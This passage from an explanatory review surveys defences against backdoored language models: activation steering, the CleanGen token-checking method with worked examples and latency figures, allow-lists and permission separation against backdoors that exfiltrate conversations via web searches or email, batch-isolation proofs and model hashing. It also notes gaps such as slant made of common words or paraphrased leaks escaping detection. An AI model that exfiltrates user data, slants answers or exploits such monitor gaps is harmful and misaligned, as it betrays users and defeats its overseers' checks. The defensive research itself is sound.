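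A low success rate also doesn't prove that the behaviour has been removed from the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most of these appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The paper did not study the dummy method, but its result is a reason to test a treated model again after any further fine-tuning.

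### Can steering switch a backdoor off?

Activation steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets how far to move along it. A small α may have no effect, and a large one can make the text incoherent.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. To avoid relying on the trigger, they built the direction v from six questions that Anthropic had published for a probe, a simple detector that uses a model's activations to catch sleeper agents. This direction worked no better than random ones, so a direction can evidently help to detect a behaviour without controlling it. They also found no single setting that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable.

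A steering direction built from the trigger worked better. This fits the finding that triggers change activations in a characteristic way, which steering can counteract. But an owner who knew the trigger could block it in the input or retrain the model on it. Finding an unknown trigger by working backwards from the bad behaviour is not yet practical, since Qin and colleagues' method failed outside simple test cases.

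Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage steering does to a model's written answers. A steered model may still choose the right option but write poor summaries, so an owner who tries steering should read what the model writes.

### Correcting the model as it writes

CleanGen accepts that the backdoor will stay in the model and tries to keep its effects out of the text. A second model, the reference, checks each token that the suspect model proposes:

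suspicion score = (probability from the suspect model) / (probability from the reference model)

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. The suspect model then continues from the corrected text.

Suppose the suspect model is summarizing the invented article about Harwick's bridge, which says the bridge will close for 14 weeks. These probabilities are made up:

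| Proposed token | Suspect model | Reference model | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4", as the number of weeks | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | Replaced, probably with "14" |
| "weeks" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.1 | Kept |
| "botched", describing the repairs | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | Replaced |
| "overdue", describing the repairs | 0.60 | 0.06 | 10 | Kept |

The wrong number stands out because the reference model is given the same article and gives "14" a high probability. CleanGen therefore looks promising against false facts in summaries, although Li and colleagues did not test it on them. Slant is harder to detect in principle. A probability can't exceed 1, so a word to which the reference model gives a probability above 5% can never reach a score of 20. CleanGen would miss a slant made up entirely of such words.

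CleanGen reduced negative answers about Biden from 35% to 2%, and the rate stayed between 1% and 4% at thresholds from 5 to 50. It may work against slant because replacing a few loaded words early in an answer also changes what the model writes next. CleanGen cut the rates for all five attacks in the earlier table to 3% or less, with almost no change in MT-Bench scores. On requests without a trigger, it replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens.

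The second model makes writing slower. To save time, CleanGen lets the suspect model write k tokens and has the reference model score them all in one pass. If one is suspicious, CleanGen discards everything after it as well. If q is the probability that CleanGen replaces a token, and a pass through either model takes equally long, the time per token compared with no defence is:

(k + 1) · q / [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

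With q at 8.9% and k at 4, this gives 1.43. The measured average was 1.30, with a range from 1.19 to 1.50. Checking every token separately raised the average to 1.85. Checking 20 at a time raised it to 1.93, because the suspect model had to rewrite more discarded text.

These results come from models with about 7 billion parameters, most of them from 2023, paired with reference models of similar ability. A much weaker reference model might override a strong one whenever the strong one's output depended on knowledge the weaker one lacked. An owner also needs access to both models' token probabilities, which not every online service provides.

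CleanGen fails if both models have the same backdoor. If the reference model also gives the wrong "4" a high probability, such as 0.85, the score is only 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.1, and the error stays. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but did not test it. When they tested reference models with a different attacker's backdoor, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

The reference model could realistically contain the same backdoor as the suspect model. The two must divide text into the same tokens, which encourages owners to choose a reference model from the same family. If both were built on the same pre-trained model, both would inherit any backdoor planted during its pre-training.

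### Limiting what a backdoored model can do

Other defences assume that the model stays compromised, and each protects against only some harms.

| Defence | Harm it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking summaries against the source | False facts | Tested on accidental errors |
| Comparing independently trained models | Slanted opinions, false claims | CleanGen tested a word-by-word version |
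| Restricting outbound addresses | Theft of conversations and stored data | Zhang and Pei recommend it but did not test it |
| Separating the right to read memory from the right to send | Theft of stored data | Zhang and Pei recommend it but did not test it |
| Isolating customers' requests | Leaks between customers | Tested, with a formal guarantee |
| Recording where models and data came from | Any harm from a swapped or altered model | Zhang and Pei recommend it but did not test it |

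Checking a summary against its source doesn't depend on the trigger or on how the backdoor got into the model. The best checker described earlier caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims in news summaries, so it can reduce the damage but not prevent it. The owner should use a different model as the checker, because if the trigger is a name in the article, a backdoored model checking its own summary would encounter it again. Source checks can't help when there is no source, as with an open question about a politician, or when every statement is accurate but the selection is unfair.

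Comparing several models' answers suits these cases better. If one model is harsh about a company and two others are not, a person can look into the difference. Suppose each of three models has a 1% chance of a backdoor on a given topic. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least two are backdoored is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,400. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that the same poisoned dataset reached all three models, the risk is at least 1 in 200. Models from different companies learn from many of the same web pages, so they are only partly independent. Models without backdoors also disagree about politics, so disagreement justifies an investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

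### Keeping private text inside the application

The most direct defence against theft of conversations and stored data is to restrict where an agent can send data. Zhang and Pei, whose Back-Reveal attack hides stolen data in a web search, recommend an allow-list of approved addresses. A request to the attacker's server would then fail even if the backdoor activated. The list would also have to cover email recipients to stop the backdoor that emails a conversation to the attacker.

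An allow-list is easy to adopt for an assistant that consults only a company's own documents. It is much harder for a general research assistant, which is useful because it can reach sites that nobody listed in advance. Many applications make the problem worse by asking for permission only once per tool, so a user who approves "web search" has approved every address and every piece of text the agent might put in a request.

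Zhang and Pei therefore also suggest inspecting each request. Software could limit how much data a tool sends and flag long, unreadable strings or anything taken from the session memory. A size limit would stop a full conversation more reliably than a name and home address, which take up little space. Legitimate applications also encode data in web requests, so a filter that checks only for encoded text would raise many false alarms. Malicious calls were easier to detect with the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, because they all contained the same command.

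Another defense is to separate permissions, so that once an agent has read the user's stored details, it cannot contact outside servers until the user, or a stricter part of the software, approves the request. This would interrupt Back-Reveal, which needs to do both in the same task. It would also make the agent somewhat less convenient, because someone who asks for nearby care homes wants it to use their location in a web search.

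This separation protects only what the agent has to fetch from memory. Anything the user has just typed is already in the model's context, and Wen and colleagues' email backdoor copies the conversation from there. An application that handles confidential conversations would have to restrict sending from the start.

Neither measure protects a system prompt, because the attacker reads it in the model's reply. The operator can search each reply for passages from the prompt before showing it, which should catch the exact copies that Wen and colleagues' model produced. The search would be less reliable against a backdoor that paraphrased the prompt.

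Someone who changes a model's architecture, the structure of its calculations, can make it leak text between customers, whether or not they also change its trained parameters. Online services often process several customers' requests together in a batch to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* shows that an altered architecture can copy one customer's text into another's reply, or control what the other customer sees.

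The same researchers developed a defence that traces how information flows through the model's calculations and proves that each output depends only on its own customer's input. They applied it to models on Hugging Face and found more than 200 with unintended leaks between requests. The cause was dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory and can base the rounding on the whole batch. This is the only containment method here with a formal guarantee, but it doesn't stop a backdoored model from emailing a customer's own conversation to an attacker.

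### Keeping records of models and data

Records of a model's origin help against attackers who replace or alter a finished model. The owner can store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if any parameter changes. Checking the hash before each use would expose an edit by Lazarus, the method that plants a backdoor by changing a few neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends treating weights like software code, auditing them before deployment and monitoring them for later changes.

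Without the original file, the owner has to rely on detection. The Lazarus researchers had AI agents build detectors for such edits, which flagged 91.4% of the altered models but also 9.7% of the unaltered ones. Comparing hashes avoids nearly all of these false alarms, but a match only shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the original hash. If the original developer trained on poisoned data, the hash will match even though the model contains a backdoor.

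Hashes also help little with models that are meant to differ from the original. Harabor and colleagues point out that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them. A useful record for such a model would have to include who changed it, how, and with what data, and the owner would still have to trust whoever wrote the record.

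Records of training data are most useful after someone discovers a poisoned dataset. A company with these records can identify which of its models were trained on that dataset, withdraw them, and retrain from versions saved before the poisoned data was introduced.
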